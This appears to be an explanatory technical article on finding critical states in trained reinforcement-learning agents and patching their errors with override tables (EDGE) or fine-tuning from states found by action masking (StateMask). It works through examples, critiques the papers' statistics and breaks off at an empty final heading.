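# Patching policy errors in trained reinforcement learning agents by intervening at critical states

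## Policies, critical states and patches

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and rewarding it for good results. A trained agent can do well in almost every situation and still fail because of its actions in the few that decide the outcome. Patching means trying to correct its behaviour in those few situations without changing the rest of what it has learned. Researchers have tried this on programs that play Pong and Go, on drones and robots, and on language models that use software tools.

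The obvious alternative is to retrain from scratch, which is expensive for a large agent. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on improving agents whose training has stalled, gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft at grandmaster level. Its training took more than a month on specialised chips, and repeating such a run can cost millions of dollars. A second run is also not guaranteed to remove the old mistake.

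### States, values and advantages

At every step the agent is in a state, which is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the state is the position of the paddles and the position and direction of the ball. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that is often zero. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to the end of the task. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

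The return of an episode is the total reward the agent collects in it. Researchers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, and γ is 1, the expected return equals the success rate.

Three quantities describe how good a state or an action is for a given policy. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that. The difference between them is the advantage:

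A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose an agent reaches a fork in 20% of its episodes, always goes left there, and then succeeds 30% of the time. If it went right and then followed its usual policy, it would succeed 80% of the time. Episodes that never reach the fork succeed 90% of the time. At the fork, V is 0.3 and the action value of going right is 0.8, so going right has an advantage of 0.5. Going left has an advantage of zero because the agent always goes left. Its overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 78%.

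### Which states are critical

A critical state is one in which the choice of action strongly affects the final outcome. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, illustrate the idea with a car on a motorway. With no other vehicles near, it hardly matters whether the car speeds up slightly or drifts a little to one side. When the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, the car must slow down at once. They turned this into a formula by comparing the best action with an action picked at random, and called a state critical if the difference exceeds a chosen threshold:

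max Q(s,a) − mean of Q(s,a) over all actions

At the fork the two action values are 0.3 and 0.8, the mean is 0.55, and the score is 0.25.

Huang and colleagues also gave a definition that doesn't use action values, in which a state is critical when the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. This suits agents whose training rewards them for acting as randomly as they can without losing too much return. An agent trained only for return may settle on one action in each state, which would make every state look critical. Even with suitably trained agents, Huang and colleagues found the definition based on action values more reliable.

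*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) derives a closely related score, the "lazy gap", from a different setup. An agent can hand any decision to a default policy, and it is penalized for each decision it takes itself. The best strategy is to take control exactly where the lazy gap is larger than the penalty. This definition is more general than the one above because it subtracts the average action value under any default policy the designer chooses. With a uniformly random default, that average is the plain mean. With another default, the score is high where that default is weak. In one of the paper's test environments, an agent had to cross three rivers by bridge, and the default acted perfectly except on the bridges, where it moved at random. The lazy gap was zero everywhere except on the bridges.

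Other measures of spread pick out different states in the same task. In a small world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, Jacq and colleagues found that the lazy gap singled out those actions. The gap between the best and second-best action was evenly high along the whole optimal route, and the gap between best and worst mostly tracked how near the agent was to the reward. They made this comparison by eye, and they had proposed the lazy gap themselves.

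The lazy gap can also miss states that are worth patching. In a state with ten actions, where nine lead to success 90% of the time and the tenth always fails, the mean is 0.81 and the lazy gap is only 0.09, because a random choice would probably be fine. If the agent has learned the fatal action, though, correcting it is worth 0.9. With one good action and nine fatal ones, the gap rises to 0.81. The score therefore finds states where good actions are rare, but tends to miss those where only one action is fatal. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) raises a more practical objection, that learned value functions give similar numbers for a run of neighbouring states, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. It instead randomises the agent's actions and measures how the reward changes.

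An agent can already be acting correctly at a critical state. Suppose the same agent also meets, in 30% of all its episodes and never in the same episode as the fork, a second junction that looks much like the fork. Going left there succeeds 90% of the time and going right 50%. The agent correctly goes left, so there is nothing to repair, yet the lazy gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, nearly as large as at the fork. Finding errors requires a different quantity, the largest available advantage, max Q(s,a) − V(s), which is 0.5 at the fork and zero at the look-alike. With a list of critical states, developers know where to look, but they still have to check what the agent does there.

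Checking a policy can be worthwhile even when its average score looks fine. Huang and colleagues trained two driving policies with similar crash rates. One, trained for 10,000 iterations, crashed once per 700 time steps, and the other, trained for 3,000, crashed once per 640. The less trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other had mastered. The researchers then asked 60 people in which situations they would take control of the car. Participants who had seen ten critical states from each policy chose to intervene significantly more often with the worse policy, while those who had watched a one-minute drive or a set of random states did not.

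However, such a list has gaps where the agent's estimates are wrong. The action values come from the agent's training, so if a car has never learned that red lights matter, its critical states will not include them. When Huang and colleagues showed people hand-made lists for a Pong agent, a wrong action in a critical state clearly reduced their stated trust, but a missing critical state did not significantly change it.

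### Three kinds of patch

Once developers have found a state where the agent acts badly, they can override the action, fine-tune the network or repair its weights directly.

An override replaces the policy's action at run time and leaves the weights untouched. It can be as simple as a table of states and replacement actions. Its scope, the set of states in which it changes what the agent does, depends on the rule that matches states to entries. Somebody has to supply the better action, and Cheng and colleagues note in *RICE* that this can be hard when there are many actions to choose from.

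Fine-tuning trains the finished network further, changing its weights. To patch a policy this way, developers can reset a simulator to a critical state and let the agent practise from there. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) illustrates why starting mid-episode helps. It describes a chain of states with the goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With a chain length of 50, an agent that tries actions at random needs on the order of 10^15 steps to reach the goal, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. Starting the agent closer to the goal avoids this wait, but requires an environment that developers can reset at will, such as a simulator rather than a public road.

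Direct weight repair also changes the weights, but without further training in the environment. Developers specify what the network should output in certain states and compute a weight change that produces those outputs. They can also require outputs in other states to stay the same. Preservation means keeping correct behaviour while repairing errors. A side effect is a change for the worse in a state or episode that developers did not intend the patch to alter.

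### When a replaced action cannot do harm

There is a theorem behind the hope that small corrections are safe. Kakade and Langford proved that the difference in expected return between any two policies is the sum of the old policy's advantages, collected along the episodes of the new one:

J(new) − J(old) = E[ A(s₀,a₀) + γA(s₁,a₁) + γ²A(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Here J is the expected return, A is the advantage under the old policy, and E averages over the states and actions of the new policy. Researchers call this the performance difference identity.

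The proof sums the discounted advantages along an episode. On average, the advantage of a step equals its reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. In the sum, the value of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the starting state, which is the difference in question.

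Suppose the new policy is the old one with a patch. Outside the patch's scope, the agent acts as before, and the old policy's average advantage in each state is zero, so only the steps at which the patch fires contribute to the sum. If the replacement has a non-negative advantage in each state where the patch fires, the sum cannot be negative and the expected return cannot fall. This holds even if the patch sends the agent into parts of the task it has rarely seen, because the advantage already accounts for how well the old policy performs there. The study notes *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021) present a version for single states from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, in which no state's value goes down if the new action in every state is worth at least as much as the old policy's value there.

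An exact patch makes the agent go right at the fork and changes nothing else. It fires in 20% of episodes with an advantage of 0.5, so it raises success by 0.2 × 0.5, or ten percentage points, from 78% to 88%.

All this assumes that the agent observes the full state. If it doesn't, two different situations can look identical to the agent, and a patch that fires in one will also fire in the other. The replacement may be good on average over the mix of situations the old agent met, but another correction earlier in the episode can change that mix, and the same replacement may then do harm.

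### How patches go wrong

The guarantee does not cover a real patch if the developers misjudged the advantage, the patch applies too widely, the same weights determine actions in many states, or the correction works only if later actions also change to match it.

The true advantage of an action is unknown in any sizeable task, so developers estimate it. Suppose they test each alternative action with ten trial runs, in states where the agent's own action succeeds 30% of the time. An alternative that is no better will still succeed five times or more in about 15% of such tests. A developer who screens a hundred of these states, and patches wherever the alternative succeeds in at least half its trials, would add about fifteen patches that achieve nothing, or that do harm if the true rate is slightly under 30%. Kakade and Langford cite a bound for the worst case. If estimated values are off by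 at most ε, and the agent switches everywhere to the action that looks best, its return can drop by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and errors of one hundredth of the possible range, that is nearly twice the whole range, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a patch that fires at most once per episode, errors of that size in the action values can lower the return by only about two hundredths of the range, which is a good reason to patch a few states instead of revising the whole policy.

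The estimates may also come from the wrong states, because developers usually collect them in episodes of the unpatched agent, whereas the identity sums advantages over the states that the patched agent visits. Kakade and Langford addressed this by following the new policy with only a small probability at each step, so that the agent mostly stays in states where the estimates hold. If that probability is small enough, the return rises as long as the new actions are better on average over the old agent's states, even if some are worse.

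Applying a good correction too widely can cancel its benefit. If the patch for the fork also fires at the look-alike junction, where going right cuts success from 90% to 50%, overall success is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 76%, compared with 78% for the unpatched agent. The patch adds ten percentage points to overall success at the fork but subtracts twelve at the junction. It would break even if the junction appeared in 25% of episodes. A developer who tested only episodes that pass through the fork would see success there rise from 30% to 80% and miss the loss at the junction.

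A stricter matching rule can fix an override, but fine-tuning and weight repair have no such rule because the same weights produce the action in every state. A training step that makes the agent more likely to go right at the fork can also make it more likely to go right at the junction and in states nobody has thought of, and only measurement can show how far the change has spread. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) explains that steady improvement is guaranteed when a table holds a separate entry for each state. When a network or another approximation estimates the values, errors can corrupt the updates and make the policy oscillate or diverge, even with unlimited data. For a long time, no version of Kakade and Langford's cautious method kept its guarantee of improvement at every step when used with such approximations. The paper proposes a variant intended to keep it.

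Lastly, an advantage assumes that the agent returns to its old policy right after the corrected action. If the 80% at the fork came from watching an expert, who went right and then handled the narrow road that follows, it is a poor estimate for an agent that has hardly ever driven that road. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time after turning right, the patch lowers its overall success rate to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 74%, even though going right is the better plan. An override would have to cover the road as well as the turn. Fine-tuning from the fork has a better chance of working, because practice continues to the end of the episode and the later actions can change along with the first.

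## A table of corrected actions for game-playing agents

Guo, Wu and colleagues (*EDGE*, 2021) automatically built tables of replacement actions for three game-playing agents. As far as they knew, they were the first to patch policy errors using an explanation method, which here means a program that scores how much each time step of a recorded game contributed to the result.

One of the agents plays Pong. The other two control humanoid robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the agent is a runner trying to cross a finish line while another robot blocks its way. In Kick-And-Defend, it takes a penalty kick against a goalkeeper. Guo and colleagues downloaded all three agents already trained. The agents receive a reward only at the end of a game, based on whether they won or lost, so the rewards don't show which of up to 200 time steps decided the result.

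### How EDGE scores a time step

EDGE needs only recorded states, actions and results, not action values or access to the policy network. It learns to predict a game's result from the recording, and the last stage of its model is simple enough to show how much each time step contributed to the prediction. Guo and colleagues trained it on 21,500 games of Pong and more than 31,000 of each robot game.

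A recurrent neural network reads the recording in order, carrying a memory from one step to the next. At each step it combines the state and action with that memory and outputs an embedding, a short list of numbers that describes the step in context. A small additional network turns the last step's embedding into an embedding of the whole game.

A Gaussian process then converts the embeddings into one number per time step. This is a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, and a formula called the kernel defines what counts as similar. The kernel in EDGE is

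k(x, x′) = exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Θ (x − x′))

It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with the learned matrix Θ determining how fast. EDGE adds two such processes, f = αₜfₜ + αₑfₑ, where fₜ compares individual steps, including steps from different games, and fₑ compares whole games. Comparing millions of recorded steps with each other would take too long, so EDGE compares them with a few hundred learned reference points.

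The last stage is a weighted sum over the T time steps of the game:

prediction = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

For games that end in a win or a loss, EDGE has one set of weights for each outcome and converts the two sums into probabilities. A step with a large weight strongly influences the prediction, so Guo and colleagues treat the weights as importance scores. The weights are the same for every game, so step 150 gets the same score whatever happens in it. To adapt the scores to a particular game, the researchers can add the steps that are most similar to the high-scoring ones according to the kernel.

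EDGE predicted the result correctly in over 99% of test games, but the recording includes the end of the game, which makes the result easier to predict. In the lost game of Pong that Guo and colleagues use as an illustration, EDGE gives the highest scores to the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball. By then it may be too late for any action to save the point, so these steps may not be critical states even though they reveal the result.

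The researchers therefore also tested the scores by changing the agent's actions. They took the highest-scoring steps of a recorded game and found the longest unbroken run among them. Then they replayed the game up to that run, substituted random actions throughout it, and let the agent finish. A method did well if a short run of random actions changed the result a lot. EDGE did better than the four other methods in all three games. In the supplement to *EDGE*, the researchers also tested the steps where the agent's own value function was highest, and these did poorly. A high value means that the agent will probably win from there, which can be true even when its choice of action doesn't matter.

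However, this test counts a win turned into a loss the same as a loss turned into a win, so it finds critical states, but the agent's actions in those states are not necessarily errors.

### Building and using the table

To build the patch, Guo and colleagues collected games that the agent had lost and used EDGE to find the five consecutive steps that mattered most in each. They replayed each game ten times up to the start of those steps, each time taking random actions for five steps and then checking whether the agent won. When it did, they stored the states from those five steps in a table with the random actions taken in them.

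In live play, the patched agent looks up each state it reaches in the table. If the state is there, the agent takes the stored action. Otherwise it follows its policy. States made of continuous measurements rarely repeat exactly, so the researchers treated two states as the same if their L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, was below 0.0001. A state in the robot games has 380 entries, so the entries of two matching states differ by less than 0.0000003 on average. Thresholds ten times larger and ten times smaller gave similar results.

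The patch therefore covers only near copies of recorded states. It works only because an agent's games tend to start from similar states and then follow the same policy, so near copies recur. If the agent makes the same mistake in a hundred slightly different positions, the table needs a hundred entries.

The tight match also makes a five-step correction fragile. Each stored action leads to the next stored state only if the game responds almost exactly as it did in the replay. If the opponent moves slightly differently, the match fails and the agent returns to its old policy before finishing the correction.

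### Gains of one to three points

Guo and colleagues measured the change in win rate over 500 games and repeated the experiment three times. They also built tables from steps chosen by other scoring methods. Rudder divides the predicted reward among the time steps, and saliency measures how sensitive the prediction is to each step. Attention and rationale nets learn to weight or select steps before making a prediction. The changes below are in percentage points.

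| Score used to choose the steps | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | +2.75 | +2.91 | +1.21 |
| Rudder | +1.89 | +1.76 | +0.96 |
| Saliency | −1.13 | +0.92 | +1.17 |
| Attention | −0.58 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Rationale net | −3.66 | +1.68 | +1.21 |

In 500 games, a gain of 2.75 points is about 14 extra wins, and 1.21 points is about six. EDGE had the best or joint best result in each game, but the comparison doesn't include a table built from randomly chosen steps, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from finding critical states and how much from trying random actions in lost games until one worked.

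Gains this small are also hard to distinguish from chance. The standard error of a win rate p measured over n games is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an agent that wins 90% of 500 games, it is about 1.3 percentage points. A gain is the difference between two measured win rates, which raises the standard error to 1.9 points, and averaging three independent repeats lowers it to 1.1. The gains in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass are about two and a half standard errors, and the gain in Kick-And-Defend is about one. If all three repeats shared a single measurement of the unpatched agent, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and even the larger gains would be less than two standard errors. At win rates closer to 50%, these standard errors would be up to two thirds larger.

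The error would be smaller if the patched and unpatched agents played the same 500 games, with the same starting positions and random numbers, because the result could then change only in games where the patch fired. The small spread between the repeats, which in Kick-And-Defend was 0.13 points, or less than one game in 500, suggests some overlap of this kind. The significance tests in the supplement to *EDGE* compare EDGE with the other scores, not the patched agent with the unpatched one, so they don't show whether the patch made a significant difference. In Kick-And-Defend, EDGE did not differ significantly from three of the four other scores.

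The researchers write in the supplement that saliency never led to a winning replay in Pong, so its table was empty and the patch changed nothing. Yet they list changes of −1.13, −1.91 and −2.38 points for saliency in three versions of the experiment. If the table was empty, those changes are noise, and they are about as large as the gains in question. Some of the same researchers later reran the patch on the two robot games and found almost no gain, which is another reason for doubt.

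### Harm is easier than repair

Guo and colleagues also used EDGE to make the agents lose. They scored 2,000 won games, picked the 30 time steps most often identified as critical, and forced the agent to act at random at those steps in 500 new games. The win rate fell by 65.47 points in Pong, 43.47 in Kick-And-Defend and 35.13 in You-Shall-Not-Pass. In Pong, random actions at just ten steps lowered the win rate by 61.87 points, compared with at most 13.20 when the ten steps were chosen using any of the other scores. Differences that large can't be due to chance, so EDGE did find steps where the Pong agent's actions matter a great deal.

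With the table, the same agent gained 2.75 points. A well-trained agent already acts correctly in most critical states, so a random action there usually replaces a good one. Actions that save the game are harder to find than actions that lose it, because there are perhaps only a few of them. The attack also affects every game that lasts long enough, whereas the table has an effect only when the agent reaches a stored state.

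There was less room for improvement than for damage, but that only partly explains the result. The supplement to *EDGE* reports that the unpatched Pong agent met a state from the table and went on to lose in 14% of its games. The net gain of 2.75 percentage points is about a fifth of that.

Guo and colleagues achieved a much larger gain when they knew what was causing the losses. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, an opponent trained to exploit the runner can win by deliberately falling over, which somehow makes the runner fall too. EDGE scored these moments high in a lost game and lower in a won game. When they hid the opponent from the runner at the critical steps, the runner's win rate against this opponent rose by 35.30 points. With steps chosen by the other scores, it rose by 8.54 to 25.42 points. This patch changes what the agent observes instead of overriding its actions, and it needs no search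 for a better action because the same correction works in many games. These figures are for the exploiting opponent. The runner has to dodge an ordinary blocker, so hiding one could lower its win rate.

### One lucky win

The table has no such common correction, and an action enters it after a single win. Every replay draws new random actions, so ten replays test ten different sequences once each. Suppose every random sequence from some state has the same 10% chance of winning. The chance that at least one of ten replays ends in a win is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. It is 88% with 20 replays and 96% with 30. The table will probably end up with an entry for this state even though no sequence is better than the others.

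Such an entry can make the agent lose more often. The researchers replayed only lost games, but a lost game can pass through a state from which the agent usually wins. If the agent's own actions win 80% of the time from that state, a stored sequence that wins 10% of the time sharply lowers its win rate there, even though the sequence looks like an improvement on the one lost game.

Even when real repairs exist, lucky sequences can outnumber them. Suppose one random sequence in 20 is a real repair that wins 80% of the time, and the others win 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 replays, 50 use a real repair and produce 40 wins, and the other 950 produce 95. About 70% of the stored sequences are then lucky ones. Replaying each winner once more, which takes only 135 extra replays, and keeping those that win again would leave 32 real repairs and nine or ten lucky sequences.

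All this depends on how random the rest of the game is. If both players and the simulator were deterministic, one win would prove that the sequence works from that exact state.

### More replays, more side effects

The supplement to *EDGE* contains a direct test of what happens as the table grows. The researchers replayed each lost game 10, 20 or 30 times, with these results for the steps chosen by EDGE:

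| Replays per lost game | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.75 | +2.91 | +1.21 |
| 20 | +4.84 | +3.01 | +4.02 |
| 30 | +0.80 | +2.79 | +3.92 |

In Pong, most of the gain disappeared between 20 and 30 replays. The researchers attribute this to the same state occurring in both won and lost games, so an entry that saves one game can lose another. A larger table corrects more errors but also introduces more, and eventually the new errors outweigh the extra corrections.

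The other scores offer some support for this. Across five scores and three games, the result got worse between 20 and 30 replays in 13 of 15 cases, though often by only a fraction of a point. These cases are not independent, and the Pong figures vary widely. With attention, for example, the change went from −0.58 to −4.00 and back to −1.23. With 30 replays, Rudder's table, at +3.28, did better than EDGE's.

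Pong may be especially prone to such side effects because the researchers recorded each state as a single snapshot of the screen. A snapshot doesn't show the ball's direction, so situations that call for different actions can share an entry in the table.

Guo and colleagues reported only net changes in win rate, which can hide a lot of harm. If a patch adds 14 wins overall, it could have repaired 14 games and ruined none, or repaired 40 and ruined 26. Counting the two separately would require playing the same games with and without the patch. The researchers suggest searching for the best number of replays. But a developer who picks 20 replays because that number scored highest needs to measure the gain on fresh games, since some of the +4.84 may be luck.

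To reduce side effects, the researchers tried having the agent take the stored action only with probability P when it reaches a stored state, and otherwise follow its old policy. They set P to 0.14, the share of 500 unpatched games in which the agent met a stored state and then lost. In Pong, this reduced the loss with rationale nets from 3.66 to 1.77 points and turned a 0.58-point loss with attention into a 0.13-point gain. But it also reduced the gain with EDGE from 2.75 to 1.28 points and the gain with Rudder from 1.89 to 0.68.

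This remedy weakens good and bad entries alike. If at most one entry fired per game, the agent would keep 14% of the original gain, or about 0.4 points. The measured gain of 1.28 points is higher, but the difference is within the standard error. If a correction needs all five stored actions, the chance of completing it drops to 0.14⁵, or about 1 in 19,000.

The formula for P is also questionable. An agent that rarely loses gets a low P even if it loses every game in which it meets a stored state, and in that case it should use the table every time. It would make more sense to count, for each entry, how often the unpatched agent wins after passing through that state, and to delete the entries where it usually wins.

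The researchers also tried to transfer the corrections from the table into the policy network by training it to reproduce the stored actions. They found that this barely worked, because the training often erased what the network had learned before. The table had avoided this problem by leaving the network's weights unchanged.

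## Retraining from critical states found by randomising actions

Two years after *EDGE*, Cheng and colleagues, three of whom had worked on it, developed StateMask. In StateMask, the agent practises from critical states and has to discover better actions itself. To find those states, StateMask randomises the agent's actions during play and learns from the effect on the reward, whereas EDGE looks for patterns in recorded games.

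### Learning which actions don't matter

StateMask adds a second neural network, the mask network, to a trained agent whose weights stay fixed. At every step, the mask network takes the state as input and outputs 0 to keep the agent's chosen action or 1 to replace it with a different action picked at random. It is trained to randomise actions where this leaves the agent's expected return unchanged. A state's importance score is the probability that the mask network outputs 0 in that state.

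In Pong, random movements just after the agent hits the ball towards its opponent rarely affect the result, but random movements just before the ball reaches its paddle will probably lose the point. The trained mask network gave high scores to frames in which the ball was approaching the agent and low scores to frames in which it was moving away. The high-scoring steps come early enough for a better action to save the point, unlike the steps EDGE singled out, which were the last ones of a lost game.

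The objective is to minimise the difference between two expected returns:

| J(masked agent) − J(original agent) |

The absolute value matters when the agent makes mistakes. If the mask network were trained only to maximise the masked agent's return, it would learn to randomise bad decisions, because a random action is often better than a bad one. It would then give low scores to the states that need a patch. Cheng and colleagues tried this alternative on weaker agents in four games. In the board game Breakthrough, the masked agent's return differed from the original agent's by 29%, compared with 13% for StateMask.

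A mask network that never randomises anything would also satisfy the objective, and every state would then count as critical. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues require the average probability of masking to be at least some constant c. In training, they implement this as a bonus for masking, weighted by w. However, they set w to zero in five of their ten tasks, including both robot games, which removes the bonus. The mask network probably still masks some steps in those tasks because it starts out masking many of them, and training doesn't push it to stop where masking is harmless. In Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, the researchers found that the choice of w made little difference to the quality of the scores.

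Training could overshoot if it raised the masked agent's return whenever it was too low and lowered it whenever it was too high. Cheng and colleagues therefore derived a condition under which an update cannot widen the gap:

J(old mask) ≤ J(new mask) ≤ 2 J(original agent) − J(old mask)

If the original agent succeeds 78% of the time and the masked agent 70%, the new success rate must be between 70% and 86%. The condition can hold only if the masked agent currently does no better than the original, so it offers no guarantee for a weak agent that improves when its actions are randomised. The practical algorithm also relies on approximations, although the gap shrank steadily in the researchers' training runs. In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues later simplified the procedure to a standard training algorithm with an extra reward for each masked step.

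Over 500 games per task, the masked agent's return differed from the original agent's by 5% on average. The largest difference was 15%, in the Chinese card game DouDizhu, so some of the masked decisions there mattered.

### Mistakes that StateMask finds and misses

StateMask can detect some mistakes that the lazy gap misses. In the earlier example, nine of a state's ten actions lead to success 90% of the time and the tenth always fails. The lazy gap is only 0.09, even if the agent has learned to take the tenth action. Replacing that action with any of the others raises the success rate from zero to 90%, so StateMask should give the state a high score.

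Random actions reveal a mistake only if they have a reasonable chance of correcting it. If instead only one of the ten actions is good and the agent has learned one of the nine fatal ones, the lazy gap is 0.81, but a random replacement succeeds only 10% of the time. Masking therefore changes little, and StateMask may treat the state as unimportant.

StateMask can also randomise many steps in a row, whereas the lazy gap measures the effect of one action, after which the agent returns to its policy. This matters in Pong, where the agent can usually correct one wrong movement in the next frame but not a series of them.

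Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may miss good and bad critical decisions in the same episode if their effects on the reward cancel out. This can also happen across episodes, because the objective averages over them. The agent wrongly goes left at the fork described in the first section and correctly goes left at the look-alike junction. There are only two directions, so masking always makes it go the other way. Masking the fork alone raises overall success from 78% to 88%, and masking the junction alone lowers it to 66%. But if the mask network always masks the fork and masks the junction five times out of six, success stays at exactly 78%. This solution satisfies the objective, and a bonus for masking would favour it, but it gives the fork a score of zero.

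Developers could avoid this by randomising the actions in one stretch at a time and recording whether the return rises or falls. Unlike the importance score, the direction of the change would indicate whether the agent's original decision was a mistake (a rise) or a good one (a fall).

The researchers' other stated limit is that random actions can be too dangerous in safety-critical environments. They point out that developers of such agents usually build a simulator for training, and can use it for StateMask too. The accuracy of the scores then depends on how closely the simulator matches the real environment.

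### Randomising the critical stretch

To compare importance scores, Cheng and colleagues used the fidelity test from *EDGE*, in which the agent acts at random throughout the longest unbroken run of high-scoring steps. They applied it to 500 recorded episodes of each agent, counting the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of steps as high-scoring. The fidelity score is

log(change in reward ÷ largest possible change) − log(length of run ÷ length of episode)

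If randomising 5% of an episode changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is log 10. Randomising one step out of 200 gets the same score if it changes the reward by 5% of the maximum, so a small change in reward can still produce a high score.

StateMask scored higher than EDGE, the lazy gap and ranking by value in all ten tasks and at all four percentages. However, the test suits StateMask particularly well, because its mask network learns from the effects of random actions, which the test measures, whereas EDGE learns only from recordings of normal play. In four of the games where the researchers measured running times, the agents had no action values of their own, so the researchers had to approximate them. Errors in those approximations may explain some of the lazy gap's lower scores.

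The practical differences are clearer in a second experiment, where the researchers made the agent act at random in the highest-scoring 10% of steps. Changes in win rate are in percentage points.

| Game | EDGE | Value | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.04 | −0.40 | −36.17 | −84.90 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.64 | −14.80 | −28.87 | −35.93 |
| Connect 4 | −33.33 | −26.30 | −22.57 | −35.37 |
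| DouDizhu | −0.25 | −18.60 | −25.20 | −29.94 |

Ranking by value was almost useless in Pong. StateMask had the largest effect in every game, but its lead over EDGE in Connect 4 was small. When the researchers randomised 30% of the steps in You-Shall-Not-Pass, the win rate fell by about 62 percentage points whether they chose the steps by value, the lazy gap or StateMask.

In a game of Connect 4 that the agent won, StateMask gave a high score to the agent's first move, in the centre column. That is generally the best opening move, so retraining the agent from that state would not correct an error.

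### Borrowing a method for finding software bugs

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, had already ranked states by replacing the agent's actions. They adapted statistical fault localisation, a way of finding software bugs in which programmers run many tests and record which lines of code each test executes. A line executed often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones is a likely cause of the bug.

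Pouget and colleagues treat states like lines of code, testing which ones affect whether a run passes. The first time the agent reaches a state in a run, a default action has a fixed chance (20% in most of their tasks) of replacing the agent's own action in that state for the rest of the run. The default is either to repeat the previous action or to take a random one. A run passes if its reward exceeds a chosen threshold. For each state, the researchers count the runs that passed and failed with the agent's own action and with the default. If 75% of runs fail with the default in a state and only 30% fail without it, the agent's own choice there probably matters.

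If more runs pass with the default than with the agent's own action, the agent is probably making a mistake. Pouget and colleagues used these counts to find important decisions rather than mistakes, but developers could also use them to find states that need a patch.

The method needs several runs through each state, so it works only if states recur. For Atari video games, the researchers reduced the screen to 18 by 14 grey pixels and treated identical reduced screens as the same state. This can merge situations that need different actions, which may also have happened with EDGE's table in Pong.

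To test their ranking, Pouget and colleagues let the agent choose its own actions only in the highest-ranked states and used a default action everywhere else. In Pong, when the default was to repeat the previous action, the agent kept 90% of its performance while choosing its own actions in 21% of the recorded states, which accounted for 42% of its steps. With a random ranking, it had to choose in 79% of the states. When the default was a random action, the agent had to choose its own actions in 96% of steps, even with the researchers' ranking. Many decisions in Pong are therefore unimportant only if the alternative is to repeat the previous action. StateMask compares the agent only with random play, so it can give these decisions a high score.

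In six of the 23 Atari games, the agent never regained 90% of its performance, even when it used its own actions in every ranked state. This was partly because it kept reaching unranked states, where it used the default. In Boxing, unranked states made up 75% of the states it visited.

In a smaller experiment in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Pouget and colleagues compared a good policy with one whose training they had stopped early. The two policies chose the same action in 80% of the tenth of states ranked most important, but in only about 64% of states overall. The researchers suggest that training fixes the most important decisions first. If that is true of other tasks, a partly trained agent needs the least correction in the states ranked most important.

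A later paper, *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023), ranks groups of states whose decisions jointly affect success, and argues that this is more accurate than ranking states individually. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 method by Liu and colleagues in which one network predicts the reward from a video of the agent while another learns which frames it can hide. Like EDGE, this method may pick moments that come too late to change the result.

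### Practising from the critical stretch

To patch an agent, Cheng and colleagues use the importance scores to find the most critical unbroken stretch in each of a set of episodes. They replay each episode to the start of that stretch and fine-tune the policy from there to the end of the game. Nobody has to supply a better action, and the correction doesn't depend on the agent meeting an almost identical state again.

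The researchers repeated the patch with each of the importance scores. These are the gains in win rate, in percentage points, for the six games that end in a win or a loss:

| Game | EDGE | Value | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +1.13 | +0.53 | +1.47 | +1.87 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +0.07 | +1.07 | +0.12 | +2.42 |
| Kick-And-Defend | +1.03 | +0.70 | +0.97 | +1.37 |
| Connect 4 | +2.00 | +1.47 | +1.33 | +2.40 |
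| Tic-Tac-Toe | +0.03 | +0.23 | +0.20 | +2.47 |
| DouDizhu | +0.00 | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.47 |

StateMask gave the best result in every game, though often by less than one point. The Pong agent won about 91% of its rounds before the patch, so a gain of 1.87 points removed about a fifth of its losses. The patch gained 0.4 points more with StateMask than with the lazy gap, which is two wins in 500. The two methods differed by 49 points in the earlier experiment with random actions, so a score that is much better at finding critical states may be only slightly more useful for repairing mistakes.

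The fine-tuned agents play complete games in the test, so their win rates include any side effects. But Cheng and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues before them, reported only the net change in win rate.

### Three repeats that agree too well

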